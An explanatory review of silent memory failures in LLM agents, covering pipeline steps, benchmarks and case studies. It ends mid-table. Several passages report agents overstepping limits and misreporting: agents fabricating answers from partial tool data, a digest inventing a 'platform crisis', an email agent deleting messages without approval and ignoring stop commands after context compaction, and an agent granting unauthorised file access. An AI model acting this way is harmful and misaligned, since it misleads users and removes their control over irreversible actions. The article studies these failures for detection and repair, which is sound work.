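# Silent Memory Failures in LLM Agents: Causes and Detection

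## What is agent memory, and when does it fail silently?

An LLM agent is a program that uses a large language model (LLM), a system that learns from text to produce text, to hold conversations, call software tools and work through tasks. The model keeps nothing between requests, so anything it needs to know about a particular user must be in the text it receives with each request. Agent memory supplies that text across sessions. It consists of a memory store, a collection of text entries outside the model, and the code that writes and looks up those entries. *From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, describes the store as a bridge between the model's frozen parameters and a changing world.

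Failures in this kind of memory are easy to miss because the agent can still answer in confident, well-formed prose. An entry may never reach the store, may change once there, or may not be retrieved when it is needed to answer a question. Such a failure is silent when its error signal never reaches a person or program that can act on it.

Instead of using a memory store, a developer can give the model the whole history every time. This only works if the history fits in the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, measured in word fragments called tokens. Chhikara, Khant and colleagues (2025), in *Mem0*, listed windows from 128,000 tokens for GPT-4 to at least 10 million for Google's Gemini. They argued that bigger windows only postpone the problem, because months of conversation outgrow any window and the one remark that matters may be buried in hours of talk about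 programming. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LongMemEval*, found that GPT-4o answered 87% of their questions correctly when it saw only the sessions containing the evidence, but 60.6% when it saw the full history of about 115,000 tokens. GPT-4o is a 2024 model, so the gap may well be smaller now. Full-history approaches also use more tokens. Mem0's *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026), a vendor's account of its own product, reports more than 25,000 tokens per question for these approaches, compared with under 7,000 for retrieval from a store.

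### One fact, four steps

Suppose a user says in March, "I'm allergic to peanuts, severely," and in June opens a new session to ask what to cook for friends on Friday. For the allergy to shape the answer, it has to get through extraction, retention, retrieval and use. Garg, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MemFail*, a benchmark that tries to break memory systems one operation at a time, give a notation for the first three steps. Adding an answer $A$ completes the chain:

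$$H \to H', \qquad (H', M) \to M', \qquad (Q, M') \to R, \qquad (Q, R) \to A$$

Extraction turns the conversation history $H$ into a shorter text $H'$ that holds whatever seems worth keeping. If a user says "I am deathly allergic to peanuts", a good $H'$ would read "User has a severe peanut allergy." Garg and colleagues give the example of the statement being shortened to "allergic to peanuts", which is still true but omits how severe the allergy is.

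Retention merges $H'$ into the store $M$ to produce the new store $M'$. The system can add an entry, update or delete an old one, or leave the store unchanged. It makes that choice again after every later conversation, so the allergy entry also has to remain intact through April and May. If the user mentions in May that a nephew has outgrown his peanut allergy, a bad update could overwrite the user's own entry with the nephew's news.

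Retrieval takes the question $Q$ and selects a small set $R$ of entries. Most systems do this with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts and can be compared to find similar ones. Top-k retrieval returns the $k$ entries closest to the question, even when the match is weak. "What should I cook on Friday?" may well be closer to old recipes than to a medical remark from March.

In the use step, the LLM writes the answer $A$ from $Q$ and $R$. It can suggest satay with peanut sauce even when the allergy entry is in its prompt. The user would see the same suggestion if any of the other steps had failed.

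Researchers have not settled on names for these steps. Three of the main vocabularies, shown below, roughly correspond to each other. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which studies the model's internal activity at each step, is the source of the middle one.

| Step | Garg and colleagues | Mao and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | summarisation | write | indexing |
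| Retention | storage | manage | no separate stage |
| Retrieval | retrieval | part of read | retrieval |
| Use | reasoning | read | reading |

The categories correspond only loosely, which makes results hard to compare. Two papers could report different breakdowns of the same agent's mistakes. When a fact never reaches the store, Mao and colleagues count a write failure, since the model did not extract it. Garg and colleagues count a storage error, because they inspect only the store's final contents and cannot see which operation dropped the fact. Garg and colleagues also attribute reasoning errors to the answering model, outside the memory system, while Mao and colleagues count a wrong answer from an intact memory as a read failure.

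### How mem0 and A-MEM carry out the steps

Two open-source systems recur throughout this research. The first is mem0, in the design that Chhikara and colleagues published. Whenever a new pair of messages arrives, an LLM receives the pair, a running summary of the conversation, and ten recent messages, and returns a set of candidate facts $\Omega = \{\omega_1, \ldots, \omega_n\}$. It extracts facts only from the new pair, so a fact it misses can't enter memory later unless someone repeats it. For each candidate, the system fetches the ten most similar stored entries, and the LLM selects one of four operations: ADD to store a new fact, UPDATE to extend an old entry, DELETE to remove an entry the new fact contradicts, or NOOP to change nothing.

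A-MEM (Xu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) keeps more. It is modelled on the Zettelkasten method of linked index cards. Each memory is a note that holds the original text and the time of the exchange, to which an LLM adds keywords, tags and a description of the context, about a sentence long. The note also has a list of links to other notes and a single embedding of the original text and the LLM's additions together. When a note arrives, the system finds its nearest neighbours, and an LLM decides which to link. The LLM may also rewrite the neighbours' keywords, tags and descriptions, which the paper calls memory evolution. The peanut remark would therefore survive word for word in its note, but its keywords, tags and description could change as later notes came in.

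At question time, both systems rank entries by arithmetic. A-MEM, for instance, computes the cosine similarity between the question's embedding $e_q$ and the embedding $e_i$ of each note,

$$s_{q,i} = \frac{e_q \cdot e_i}{|e_q|\,|e_i|}$$

and takes the top $k$, usually ten. In the mem0 configuration that Mao and colleagues tested, the system returns the five nearest entries with no minimum score. Neither system makes an LLM call during retrieval, as Mao and colleagues point out, so no model reads the candidates at that step to check whether they bear on the question.

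These studies describe an older version of mem0. In April 2026, the company dropped the second half of its pipeline, explaining that overwrites sometimes erased key information and deletions removed facts that mattered later. Mem0's release notes for version 2.0.0 describe a single LLM call that only adds entries. According to its upgrade guide, search now combines embedding similarity with keyword and entity matching, and by default discards results that score below 0.1. Mao and colleagues state that they analysed the earlier architecture, and Garg and colleagues describe a mem0 that updates and deletes entries. Their findings about bad updates still apply to systems that rewrite entries, such as A-MEM. The new mem0 keeps both old and new versions of a fact, so the risk is now that search will fail to rank the current one first. This is hard to do with a similarity score because, as Luo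 and colleagues observe, outdated information can remain highly relevant in meaning even though it is false.

A much simpler design skips extraction and stores each conversation verbatim. Garg and colleagues built such a baseline, Verbatim-RAG, which keeps every conversation as one entry and retrieves by cosine similarity. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means fetching documents for a model to answer from.) Because it keeps everything, it cannot lose a fact at extraction or retention, but retrieval becomes harder and can still miss the fact. The baseline did best on questions that depend on an exact condition and worst on those that need several scattered facts at once. It almost never beat all four memory systems on a task, though it often beat at least one, and it used about as many tokens as A-MEM, which was among the systems that used the most. Wu and colleagues found a similar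 tradeoff when they replaced full conversation text with extracted facts, which lowered accuracy overall but raised it on questions that combine several sessions.

### What counts as silent

In the satay example, if the database had refused the allergy entry in March and the program had stopped with an error message, the error would have been visible and a developer could have fixed it that day. An ordinary bug can turn a visible error into a silent failure, and mem0 had such a bug until September 2026. According to Releasebot's *mem0 Release Notes* (2026), mem0's function for adding memories had been reporting records as successfully added when the underlying store had rejected them.

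Researchers call it abstention when an agent says it doesn't know. If the agent replies that it has no record of any dietary restrictions, it may have lost the user's allergy, but the loss isn't silent because the user can notice it and repeat the information. If the user never supplied the information, abstention is the right answer.

Some confident falsehoods have causes other than memory. Suppose the allergy entry is intact and the system retrieves it, but the model recommends a bottled sauce in the mistaken belief that it contains no peanuts. Researchers call this a hallucination, and repairing the memory store would not prevent it. The distinction between hallucination and memory failure is less clear at the use step, when the model has the right entry but ignores it, which is why Garg and colleagues and Mao and colleagues classify that case differently.

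A good answer can also conceal a memory failure. If the agent has lost the record of the allergy but happens to suggest lentil soup, the answer is fine and the gap in the store remains until the next question about food. Mao and colleagues call memory failures "silent by construction" because extracted facts look well formed, update decisions are always valid commands and answers read fluently, largely due to the pipeline's structure.

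### Detection and localisation

Research results often don't distinguish clearly between detection and localisation. Detection means noticing, without knowing the right answer, that a memory failure has occurred. The agent in June would need to do this before recommending the satay. Localisation means identifying which step caused a known failure. A developer needs this to choose a fix, because a fact lost during extraction calls for a better extraction prompt, while a fact that was stored but never retrieved calls for better search.

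A method that can localise failures may not be able to detect them. Mao and colleagues, for example, ran an agent on 500 questions, compared its answers with the answer key, and kept 193 failures from one model for their localisation test. The test measured whether their method could attribute each failure to one of three stages, not whether it could distinguish failures from good answers. In a deployed agent, there is no answer key to identify the failures first.

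### The usual benchmarks, and who grades them

The 500 questions come from LongMemEval, a benchmark by Wu and colleagues. Each question has its own invented history of chats between a user and an assistant. The user mentions the relevant facts in passing, such as a 45-minute commute while talking about audiobooks, and those sessions are mixed in with unrelated ones. The standard version has about 50 sessions and 115,000 tokens per question, and a larger one has 500 sessions and around 1.5 million tokens. The questions fall into seven types, including questions about facts that changed over time and facts spread over several sessions. Thirty questions rest on a false premise, such as asking how many fish are in a tank the user never mentioned, and the right response is to abstain. Labels mark where the evidence is, so researchers can score retrieval separately from the answer.

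LoCoMo, the other common benchmark, contains ten long conversations between two people, with an average of 27 sessions each. Some papers still cite its original size of 50 conversations and 7,512 questions, but the maintainer adymaharana explained on GitHub that the public release keeps only the longest conversations. According to *LycheeMemory V2* (2026), the release has 1,986 questions, of which the usual evaluation uses 1,540. *AMA* (2026) divides those into 841 that need a single fact, 282 that combine several, 321 about time and 96 that also require general knowledge. Because each conversation has about 150 scored questions, one badly stored session can make an agent get many answers wrong, whereas each history in LongMemEval has only one question.

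Most LoCoMo studies leave out its 446 adversarial questions, which test whether a system recognises that it cannot answer. Chhikara and colleagues dropped them for lack of reference answers. The headline score therefore excludes the part of LoCoMo closest to silent failure. LongMemEval keeps its thirty questions of this kind, but they make up only 6% of the total, so a system could fail all of them and still score 94%.

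Scores on both benchmarks are now high. Mem0 reports 92.5 on LoCoMo and 94.4 on LongMemEval for its managed service, up from 71.4 and 67.8 under the old design. It also warns that larger context windows or stronger models can raise such scores without any improvement in the memory. On BEAM, a benchmark with histories of up to 10 million tokens, the service scored 48.6 overall at that length and 40.0 on abstention. LoCoMo's answer key also contains errors, which matter more as scores approach the maximum.

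Most of these scores come from an LLM judge, a language model that compares an answer with the reference. Older metrics count shared words, so they can give "Alice is born in July" a high score against "Alice was born in March", as Chhikara and colleagues point out. Judges are good at grading answers as right or wrong, and the one Wu and colleagues use agrees with human experts more than 97% of the time. Identifying which step caused a failure can be harder. Garg and colleagues report 98.4% accuracy for their judge, but on short artificial tasks that each target a particular operation. Mao and colleagues report 79–84% agreement with humans when labelling failures in a full pipeline on LongMemEval. Some of the labels in that study are therefore probably wrong, so even a method that always named the right step would appear to make mistakes.

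## Why does a failed memory step raise no alarm?

Most software detects errors by checking form. A program stops and alerts someone when a file is missing, a reply takes too long or a piece of data has the wrong shape. A failed memory step in an LLM agent usually triggers none of these checks, so the pipeline continues with the wrong content. Five features of the pipeline explain this, and all five are present even when the code works as its developers intended.

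### A wrong output can still be a valid one

At extraction, the model returns a list of facts in a fixed format. The list should be empty if the user has only said good morning, but the model also returns an empty list if it overlooks a peanut allergy the user mentioned. The code that reads the list cannot distinguish the two cases, so it accepts both.

Retention can also fail without raising an alarm, because a wrong command can still be valid. In the version of mem0 that Mao and colleagues studied, the command NONE leaves the store unchanged. It is valid even when the new fact corrects an old one rather than repeating it, and the store should have changed. The other commands can fail silently too. In an example from the same study, Qwen-3 0.6B, a very small model, used UPDATE to replace a fact about the user's car with the unrelated fact that the user likes hiking. The 8-billion-parameter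 model from the same family chose NONE and kept the fact about the car.

All of these outputs would pass a format check. To catch the mistake, a checker has to read the conversation and judge what was worth keeping, the same task the first model got wrong.

### Search returns something whether or not it finds the fact

With k set to five, an agent that has lost the allergy entry still receives five entries about food when the user asks what to cook on Friday, and nothing shows that the allergy entry is missing. Entries that are close to the right one can mislead the model more than irrelevant entries do. In one case from Garg and colleagues, the user had said that a friend writes postcards to an old teacher only when in her hometown. The search returned a vaguer note about "certain visits to places", and the model answered "maybe" when the right answer was no.

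Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, measured how much the form of a failure matters. They studied calls to files, databases and web services, but a memory search is much the same for the agent, which requests data and works with what comes back. In each task, they made one call fail at a fixed point and varied only the reply. Each row below covers 324 runs (27 tasks, four models, three repetitions). "Fabricated" means that the agent asserted a wrong or unsupported answer as fact.

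| What the failing tool returned | Correct | Fabricated | Reported a problem or gave no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the real data | 42.0% | 35.2% | 22.8% |
| A valid but empty result | 55.6% | 19.8% | 24.7% |
| A statement that the data is unavailable | 60.5% | 16.0% | 23.5% |

A search with no minimum score is closest to the top row. The agent gets material it can build an answer from, and it fabricates about twice as often as when the tool returns an explicit refusal. Adding a minimum score would turn some of these cases into empty results, which is better, but one in five runs with an empty result still ended in fabrication. The effect varied a lot by model. With DeepSeek-V4, fabrication fell from 25% on partial data to zero on a refusal, while with the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B it only fell from 37% to 33%. None of the four models is among the strongest of late 2026. The tasks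 also offered another way to get the missing data, which often doesn't exist for a lost memory, so the share of correct answers is probably higher than it would be after a real memory failure.

When a tool returned incomplete or garbled data, the agents repeated the call at most once in 91% of runs. Kaynar and colleagues call it silent ingestion when an agent accepts bad data on first contact and builds on it. Telling the agents never to invent a value cut fabrication from 17.3% to 13.7% across all types of fault, but on partial data the rate went from 38% to 40%, presumably because the agents had not noticed that anything was missing. A supervising model designed to step in after an error appeared didn't help much with partial data either, and never acted in 224 of those 324 runs.

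A memory search that always returns something can hide a broken component as well as a missing fact. Some memory systems learn over time which entries to favour. *SuperLocalMemory 4.0* (2026) points out that the learning component can do nothing for months without anyone noticing, because the search still returns plausible memories even when it favours no entry over another.

### A lost fact looks like one the user never mentioned

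The answering model can receive the same prompt in June whether the user never mentioned an allergy, extraction missed it, or the stored entry ranked sixth in a search that returns five. The prompt contains a question about dinner and some entries about food, but not the March transcript, which would show whether the user mentioned an allergy. Suggesting satay is reasonable if the user never mentioned one and dangerous otherwise. Abstaining doesn't remove the ambiguity, because "I can't find any record of an allergy" is true in all three cases.

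People who study these failures run into the same problem. *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (2026) used an LLM judge to sort an agent's answers by type of failure. Its "retrieval failure" label covers both memories missing from the store and memories that the search ranked poorly. Separate labels would not have helped, because the judge's prompt contains the question, the correct answer, the agent's answer and the retrieved entries, but not the full store, which someone would have to check to tell the two cases apart.

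### The mistake surfaces later, in a different model call

Unlike a crash, which tends to happen close to its cause, a memory failure can appear months later, because extraction, retention and the final answer each use a separate call to the model. Mao and colleagues note that a bad write or update stays in the store and becomes visible only when the agent reads from it.

Each call looks normal on its own. In March, the extraction call ended normally and returned a well-formed list. The user saw a friendly reply and had no reason to suspect that the allergy hadn't been recorded. In June, the answering call received five entries and returned a sensible menu based on them. A developer who reads only the June request will see no error. To find the March error, the developer has to work back through the logs, if the system kept them.

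The delay also prevents an easy repair. If the agent had asked in March whether the user had mentioned any allergies, the user could have repeated the fact in a few seconds, but by June the user assumes that the agent knows.

### One accuracy score merges every cause

Benchmarks usually report the share of questions an agent answers correctly, and this figure combines all four steps. An invented example makes the problem concrete. Suppose 1,000 questions each depend on one fact. Extraction keeps 90% of the facts, retention preserves 95% of those, retrieval finds 85% of what remains, and the model uses 95% of the retrieved facts correctly:

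$$1000 \times 0.90 \times 0.95 \times 0.85 \times 0.95 \approx 690$$

Call this agent A. Agent B has the same retention and retrieval rates, but swapped. The product of the two rates is the same, so both agents score 69% (figures are rounded), though they lose questions at different steps.

| Step | Agent A: success rate | Agent A: questions lost | Agent B: success rate | Agent B: questions lost |
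|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 90% | 100 | 90% | 100 |
| Retention | 95% | 45 | 85% | 135 |
| Retrieval | 85% | 128 | 95% | 38 |
| Use | 95% | 36 | 95% | 36 |

The difference matters when a developer tries to improve the agent. Perfect retrieval would give agent A about 122 more right answers but agent B only 36, and a developer who has only the score can't tell which of the two agents they are working on.

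The score also doesn't show how many wrong answers are silent. In both agents, the answering model lacks the fact it needs for about 273 questions. Suppose the agent abstains on 40% of these and guesses on the rest, and that every guess is wrong. It then abstains 109 times and gives 164 wrong answers. It gives another 36 wrong answers when the model has the fact but misuses it, which brings the number of silent errors to about 200. Of the 891 answers the user receives, more than one in five is wrong with no sign of the error.

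The score would stay at 69% if the agent abstained on 80% of the cases with missing information, which would reduce the number of silent errors to 91, or if it never abstained, which would raise the number to about 310. In practice some guesses are correct, so an agent that guesses can score higher than one that abstains, which is one reason models learn to guess.

In real pipelines, a missed memory doesn't always lead to a wrong answer. *DyadMem* (2026), a benchmark with 10,074 questions that scores the steps separately, found that the best system answered 74.9% of questions correctly even though it captured only 18.6% of the memories it should have recorded. When the same system received the correct memories directly, it scored 95.0%. On a separate test of its updates, it scored 31.7%. If every question depended on one captured memory, as in the invented example, the system could not have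 answered more than 18.6% of the questions. Perhaps many of the uncaptured memories didn't matter to any question, or the model could work out the answer from related ones. Anybody who saw only the 74.9% would have had little reason to inspect extraction.

### Silent failures in one deployed agent

Benchmarks also can't show how long a silent failure lasts in everyday use. The most detailed evidence comes from *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026), an eight-week study of one personal assistant. Wu (not the Wu of LongMemEval) is an independent researcher who built and runs the system. The assistant connects several LLMs to WhatsApp and Discord through OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework. It runs about 40 scheduled jobs, keeps a knowledge base of more than 1,100 notes and sends its user regular digests. It also had 4,286 automated tests and 827 further checks on its configuration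 and behaviour.

Wu documented 22 silent incidents between 9 April and 2 June 2026, each with a full written analysis, and sorted them by how the error escaped notice.

| How the error escaped notice | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The computer behaved differently from the one used for development | 1, plus 6 smaller events within other incidents | A text-processing tool stopped on invalid characters and took a monitoring script down with it for 7 days |
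| The code relied on a false assumption | 4 | A function looked for a file in three places, all wrong, and fell back to a default for 5 days |
| A layer of software swallowed the error or stripped out its cause | 5 | An exhausted usage quota reached the user as "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway" |
| An LLM turned the error into false content | 4 | A digest announced a software release that had never happened |
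| Somebody skipped an operational step, or the diagnostic tool itself failed | 8 | A finished daily job never ran because nobody had added it to the schedule |

The failures stayed silent for between 13 hours and 60 days. In the 13-hour case, the agent saved some notes under a filename that the framework reserved for a control signal. The framework then instructed the model to answer every message with a short code and removed that code before delivery, so the user received nothing. In the 60-day case, a backup was failing because the operating system blocked access to the backup disk. The operating system also blocked the tools that Wu used to investigate, and they returned empty output, which the diagnostic scripts recorded as normal. This output was ambiguous in the same way as an empty fact list, because it looked the same whether there was nothing to find or the tools had been denied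 access.

Wu estimates that about 70% of the silent failures were found by a person reading the assistant's output, who noticed, for example, that a digest looked shallow or an expected report was missing. Automated tests found almost none, partly because an error that a test caught never became a silent incident. But some of the checks also tested nothing, and for months 67 of them ran an empty piece of code and passed. Wu reviewed the first 15 incidents and found that the checks in place beforehand could not have fully prevented any of them. The checks added afterwards would block at least half of a repeat in 13 of the 15 cases.

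Wu uses the term "fail-plausible" for the four incidents in which an LLM turned an error into believable false content. In one, a malformed character from a scraped web page corrupted a request to a model and produced an error reply. A logging function wrote the error text to the channel that the next program read as data, so the text ended up in a cache meant for research findings. Another LLM call then looked for themes in the cache, found server errors, and wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", named after a company that hosts AI models. The assistant sent this analysis to the user in its routine digest. Each program had run as coded, and the most important fix was a single operator that sent log messages to a separate channel.

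Another of the four more closely resembles a failure of agent memory. The system saved an automatic alert in the chat history as if the assistant had said it. When the user asked an unrelated question 36 minutes later, the model treated the alert as a task and told the user to change the computer's security settings. The model's reading was reasonable given its prompt, but the chat history wrongly attributed the alert to the assistant.

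These figures describe one system on one computer, and Wu does not present them as estimates for other agents. Wu and Claude, the AI model that helps develop the system and co-wrote the paper, classified the incidents with no independent check. They accept that other people might classify two or three differently. The 70% may reflect an unusually attentive user. Few of the 22 incidents involve a lost fact about a user, so the study is better evidence of how failures go unnoticed than of how often memory fails.

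The study also includes only failures that somebody eventually found. In a follow-up, *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026), Wu reports that two jobs had been calling the knowledge base's write function with options it did not recognise. The function discarded the content, saved a note containing only the name of the first option, printed "recorded" and returned a success signal. Over about five months, it left 327 such notes, which fed into searches and weekly reviews. Wu found them on 28 September 2026, after an unrelated question turned up a count of zero that should have been positive. The failure therefore began around late April, so it was probably happening during most of the first study, which did not include it.

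The follow-up describes an attempt to replace the attentive reader with an automated detector. Of 24 incidents that Wu labelled, 16 had left no trace in the user-facing text for a person or a program to find. In an offline test, the detector caught all six examples of patterns it was built to recognise and none of the four examples of new patterns. It then ran for 12 days with alarms enabled and raised none. Wu calls its precision over that period undefined, since the lack of alarms may mean either that there were no failures to find or that the detector missed them.

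Other studies suggest that silent errors are common in agent software generally. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (2026) examined public bug reports for two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini-CLI, and two development frameworks, CrewAI and LangChain. Silent errors were the most common symptom overall, with 108 reports. They made up 33 of 90 reports for Gemini-CLI but only 5 of 47 for LangChain, where most bugs caused crashes. *LogicHunter* (2026), a tool that tests agent frameworks automatically, found 40 previously unknown bugs, of which 32 were silent. Eight of the 40 were in memory, retrieval or storage. Because the tool looks for wrong results, it will turn up silent bugs, so their share of its findings is not an estimate of their share of all bugs.

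### A memory store that stayed empty

IBM had a simpler failure in a memory system it later shipped. Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues (2026) describe the system in *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* It writes short lessons from an agent's past runs and supplies them to the agent in later ones. When the team connected it to CUGA, IBM's multi-agent assistant, one code path never called the function that writes to memory. The store stayed empty (elsewhere they write that it never grew past its initial contents), and the agent kept reading from it without anyone seeing an error.

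The team had already run a 50-task evaluation with this bug in place. They found no statistically significant effect of memory on the success rate or the number of steps, but a working memory that was useless would have given the same result. Their results after the repair show that the score could have done little to reveal the bug. With GPT-4.1, memory raised task completion on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps, from 71.0% to 72.4%. That is about two tasks out of 168, and the team treats differences of less than about five as noise. They saw a clearer gain only with another model, GLM-5.3-Flash, from 87.8% to 93.2%.

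Jayaram and colleagues recommend four checks:

- Stop with a visible error whenever a task raises an exception.
- Require a minimum number of model calls for each task.
- Monitor long runs to make sure that they are still making progress.
- Confirm that the number of entries in the memory store grows.

The minimum number of model calls comes from another of their failures. A model rejected one of the request settings, the test program hid the error, and every task failed after exactly one call while the log looked plausible. All four checks are easy to run, and counting entries would probably have exposed the empty store on the first day. Counting would not have caught the failure in Wu's knowledge base, where the number of notes rose by 327 while their contents disappeared. To catch that, the program would have to read each entry back and compare it with what it had tried to save. Even this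 would miss an allergy that the extraction step never passed on, because the program would have nothing to compare.

### An instruction lost when the context was shortened

Agents that work for a long time on one task can lose information even if they don't use a memory store. When a conversation approaches the limit of the context window, many agents replace it with a summary, a step known as compaction. Compaction resembles extraction because a model selects what to keep and the rest is unavailable to later calls.

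In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, described losing control of an OpenClaw agent. According to her post, which Willison (2026) quotes on his blog, she had asked the agent to suggest emails to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to". Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, during which the agent "lost my original instruction". It began deleting emails and ignored several messages telling it to stop, and she had to run to the computer to end it. Goldman (2026) reports in the *Fortune* article *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that the same workflow had worked well for weeks on a test inbox.

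Accounts differ on the damage. Goldman wrote that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) refers to an attempt to delete emails. The cause is also less certain than the first post suggests. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes a later reply in which Yue said that she had removed all the "be proactive" instructions she could find but might have missed one, and that she hadn't figured that part out. The deletions were easy to notice, but nothing signaled that the instruction had dropped out of the summary.

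In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) based an experiment on this incident. An agent running on the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b was instructed to review an inbox and not to act until told. After 100,000 tokens, the system compacted the conversation. The agent then received a scripted message, such as "continue", which prompted it to go on but did not authorise any deletion. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30.

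Only 25 of the 100 summaries kept the instruction. The agent made unapproved deletions in 28 of the 75 sessions that lost it and in 2 of the 25 that kept it. The 100 sessions came from 20 random starting points with five follow-up messages each, so they are not fully independent, but the gap is large. In the other 47 sessions that lost the instruction, the agent made no unapproved deletions, so a user would have had no sign of the loss. Repeating the instruction straight after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13.

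Wang and colleagues then placed similar constraints in other kinds of long conversations. The compaction methods they tested kept 17% of the constraints on average. Length made a large difference. On one dataset, about 90% survived in 10,000-token conversations, and the share fell as conversations approached 100,000 tokens. This may help explain why Yue's test on a small inbox didn't reveal the problem. A separate component that copied constraints out of the conversation and attached them to the summary preserved more than 90% of them.

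Standard benchmarks are poorly suited to detecting this kind of loss. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that forcing compaction barely changed the task scores of models with million-token context windows. But in real coding sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone six times more often than descriptions of what to build. An agent can often recover the state of its work by rereading the files, but an instruction such as "don't touch the database" may exist only in the conversation. A benchmark that grades only the finished program can give full marks to an agent that ignored that instruction.

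## How are facts lost or changed when they are first stored?

During extraction, the model has to decide what to store before it knows what the user will later ask. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Lossy to Verified*, call this the write-before-query barrier. In their example, a summary reduces a severe peanut allergy to "dietary preferences", so when the user later asks whether a snack is safe, the agent's memory doesn't mention the allergy.

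Better prompts can improve the guess but can't remove the need for one. *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) makes the point with a standard result from information theory. If $X$ is the original conversation, $Z = g(X)$ is the stored text and $A$ is the answer to a future question, then

$$I(A; Z) \le I(A; X)$$

where $I$ measures how much one thing reveals about another. Rewriting a conversation can preserve information about the answer or lose it, but never add any.

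*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) shows that an agent needs at least $n$ bits of storage to remember $n$ independent yes-or-no facts perfectly, when a later question may ask about any of them. There are $2^n$ possible histories, and if two of them produced the same stored text, some question would have a different right answer for each, and the agent couldn't tell which one applied. Users never ask about most of what they say, so a much smaller store can work well if the model guesses correctly what they will ask about. An entry can also be accurate today and inadequate later. *Correct Now, Insufficient Later* (2026) gives the example of a summary that describes the present correctly but leaves out an older version of a fact needed to answer a later question.

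### Missing facts

*Beyond Static Summarization* (Yang, Sun et al., 2026) describes a simulated user, Sarah Garcia, who was moving into a senior management job at Oracle and was grateful to her friends Matthew and Linda for their emotional support. Mem0 stored only that she was transitioning to the new position. When asked what role her social network had played, the agent answered "Positive influence on career growth". The correct answer was that her friends had provided insights and emotional support. The agent's answer would fit almost anyone, and a reader couldn't tell from it that the friends were missing from the store.

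Zhu and colleagues examined 378 wrong answers that a summary-only version of their system gave on LoCoMo. In 41.3% of them, the retrieved summaries did not contain the answer. In another 28.8%, the summaries had replaced a detail with something more general, such as "her home country" for Sweden. The 41.3% may include facts that were stored but that the search missed, so the share caused by omission may be smaller. The rate of storage errors also depends on the system. *MemTrace* (2026), which traces errors through several memory systems, found very few extraction errors in one of them, EverMemOS.

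### Missing conditions

Extraction can keep a fact but drop the condition attached to it. In an example from the appendix of Garg and colleagues' paper, a character called Thorne makes small clockwork automatons as a hobby, but he begins a new one "only when his motivation is 8 out of 10 or higher". When answering a question, the system retrieved two entries. One described how he builds and tests the automatons. The other mentioned a motivation chart on his workshop wall, with stickers for the weeks when his focus spikes. The entries preserved the hobby and its connection with motivation but not the threshold of 8.

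The model was asked whether Thorne would start an automaton today, with his motivation at about 5 out of 10. The correct answer is no. The model replied "Probably not a full new build right now" and added that he might tinker or do a small related task. The failure is hard to catch because the reply leans toward the correct answer. The model could infer from the chart that motivation mattered, and 5 out of 10 sounds middling. A reader would probably take the hedge for ordinary caution about another person's plans. If Thorne's motivation had been 7 out of 10, the same reasoning could easily have led the model to answer yes.

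A hedged answer isn't a reliable sign of a missing number either. In one case, a cat named Mochi naps on her catnip mouse after an uninterrupted five-minute laser-pointer chase. The system lost the five minutes, and when asked about a six-minute chase, the model answered "Very likely — but not guaranteed." In another case, Marek gives a carved wooden coin only to people who have been his friends for at least seven years. The system kept that number, but the model still told a friend of eight years "Probably — but not guaranteed." Garg and colleagues count Mochi's case as a summary failure and Marek's as a reasoning failure. The distinction is less clear than that, because the system had also weakened Marek's rule when storing it, writing that he was "usually ready" to give the coin after seven years.

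### Wrong people and invented facts

*HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for errors inside memory systems, shows how the assistant's own mistakes can enter the store. In one example, an assistant claimed to remember that a user's friends Linda and Mark had supported them. The user's reply mentioned "My friends Linda and Joseph", but the extracted entry named Mark instead of Joseph. If the user later asked for help writing thank-you notes, the agent would presumably address one to Mark.

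Names are more likely to cause errors when several people share a store. *Stale, Misattributed, or Late* (2026) put all ten LoCoMo conversations into one store, where some speakers had the same name as someone in another conversation. For questions about those speakers, 54.3% of the prompts contained a fact from somebody else's conversation. Filtering entries by conversation partner reduced this to 30.1%. Recording the speaker helps only if search uses the label. In one case from *GroupMemBench* (2026), A-MEM retrieved only entries from the wrong person, even though each of them was correctly labelled.

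Extraction can also store something that nobody established. Suppose an assistant says "since you're vegetarian" to a user who isn't, and the user doesn't correct it. If the system stores "User is vegetarian", a later request for dinner ideas gets a meat-free menu, and the user has little reason to suspect a false memory. The HaluMem benchmark contains 2,648 planted claims that the assistant makes and the user never confirms. In the shorter version of the benchmark, mem0 ignored 56.8% of them and another system, MemOS, ignored 44.9%. Yang and colleagues used a separate model to check extracted facts against the conversation. It flagged 8.4% of GPT-4o-mini's facts as unsupported, compared with 15.8% for the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, though it may have flagged some supported facts by mistake.

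### Lost doubt

An uncertain remark can look like an established fact once it is stored. Kwon (2026) studied this in *Manufactured Confidence*, using an agent that controls access to files. In one test, a user complaining about a broken coffee machine mentioned that "Alice made admin last Friday". Mem0 stored "Alice was promoted to admin around June 19, 2026." Alice was actually a viewer, the lowest clearance level. When the agent later read entries like this one, it granted her requests for files that require admin clearance.

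To find out what the agent was responding to, Kwon put the false claim directly into its prompt, without a memory system, and varied the wording. The agent could grant each request, deny it or escalate it. The table shows the percentage of 72 requests that it wrongly granted.

| How the prompt put the claim | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o mini | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
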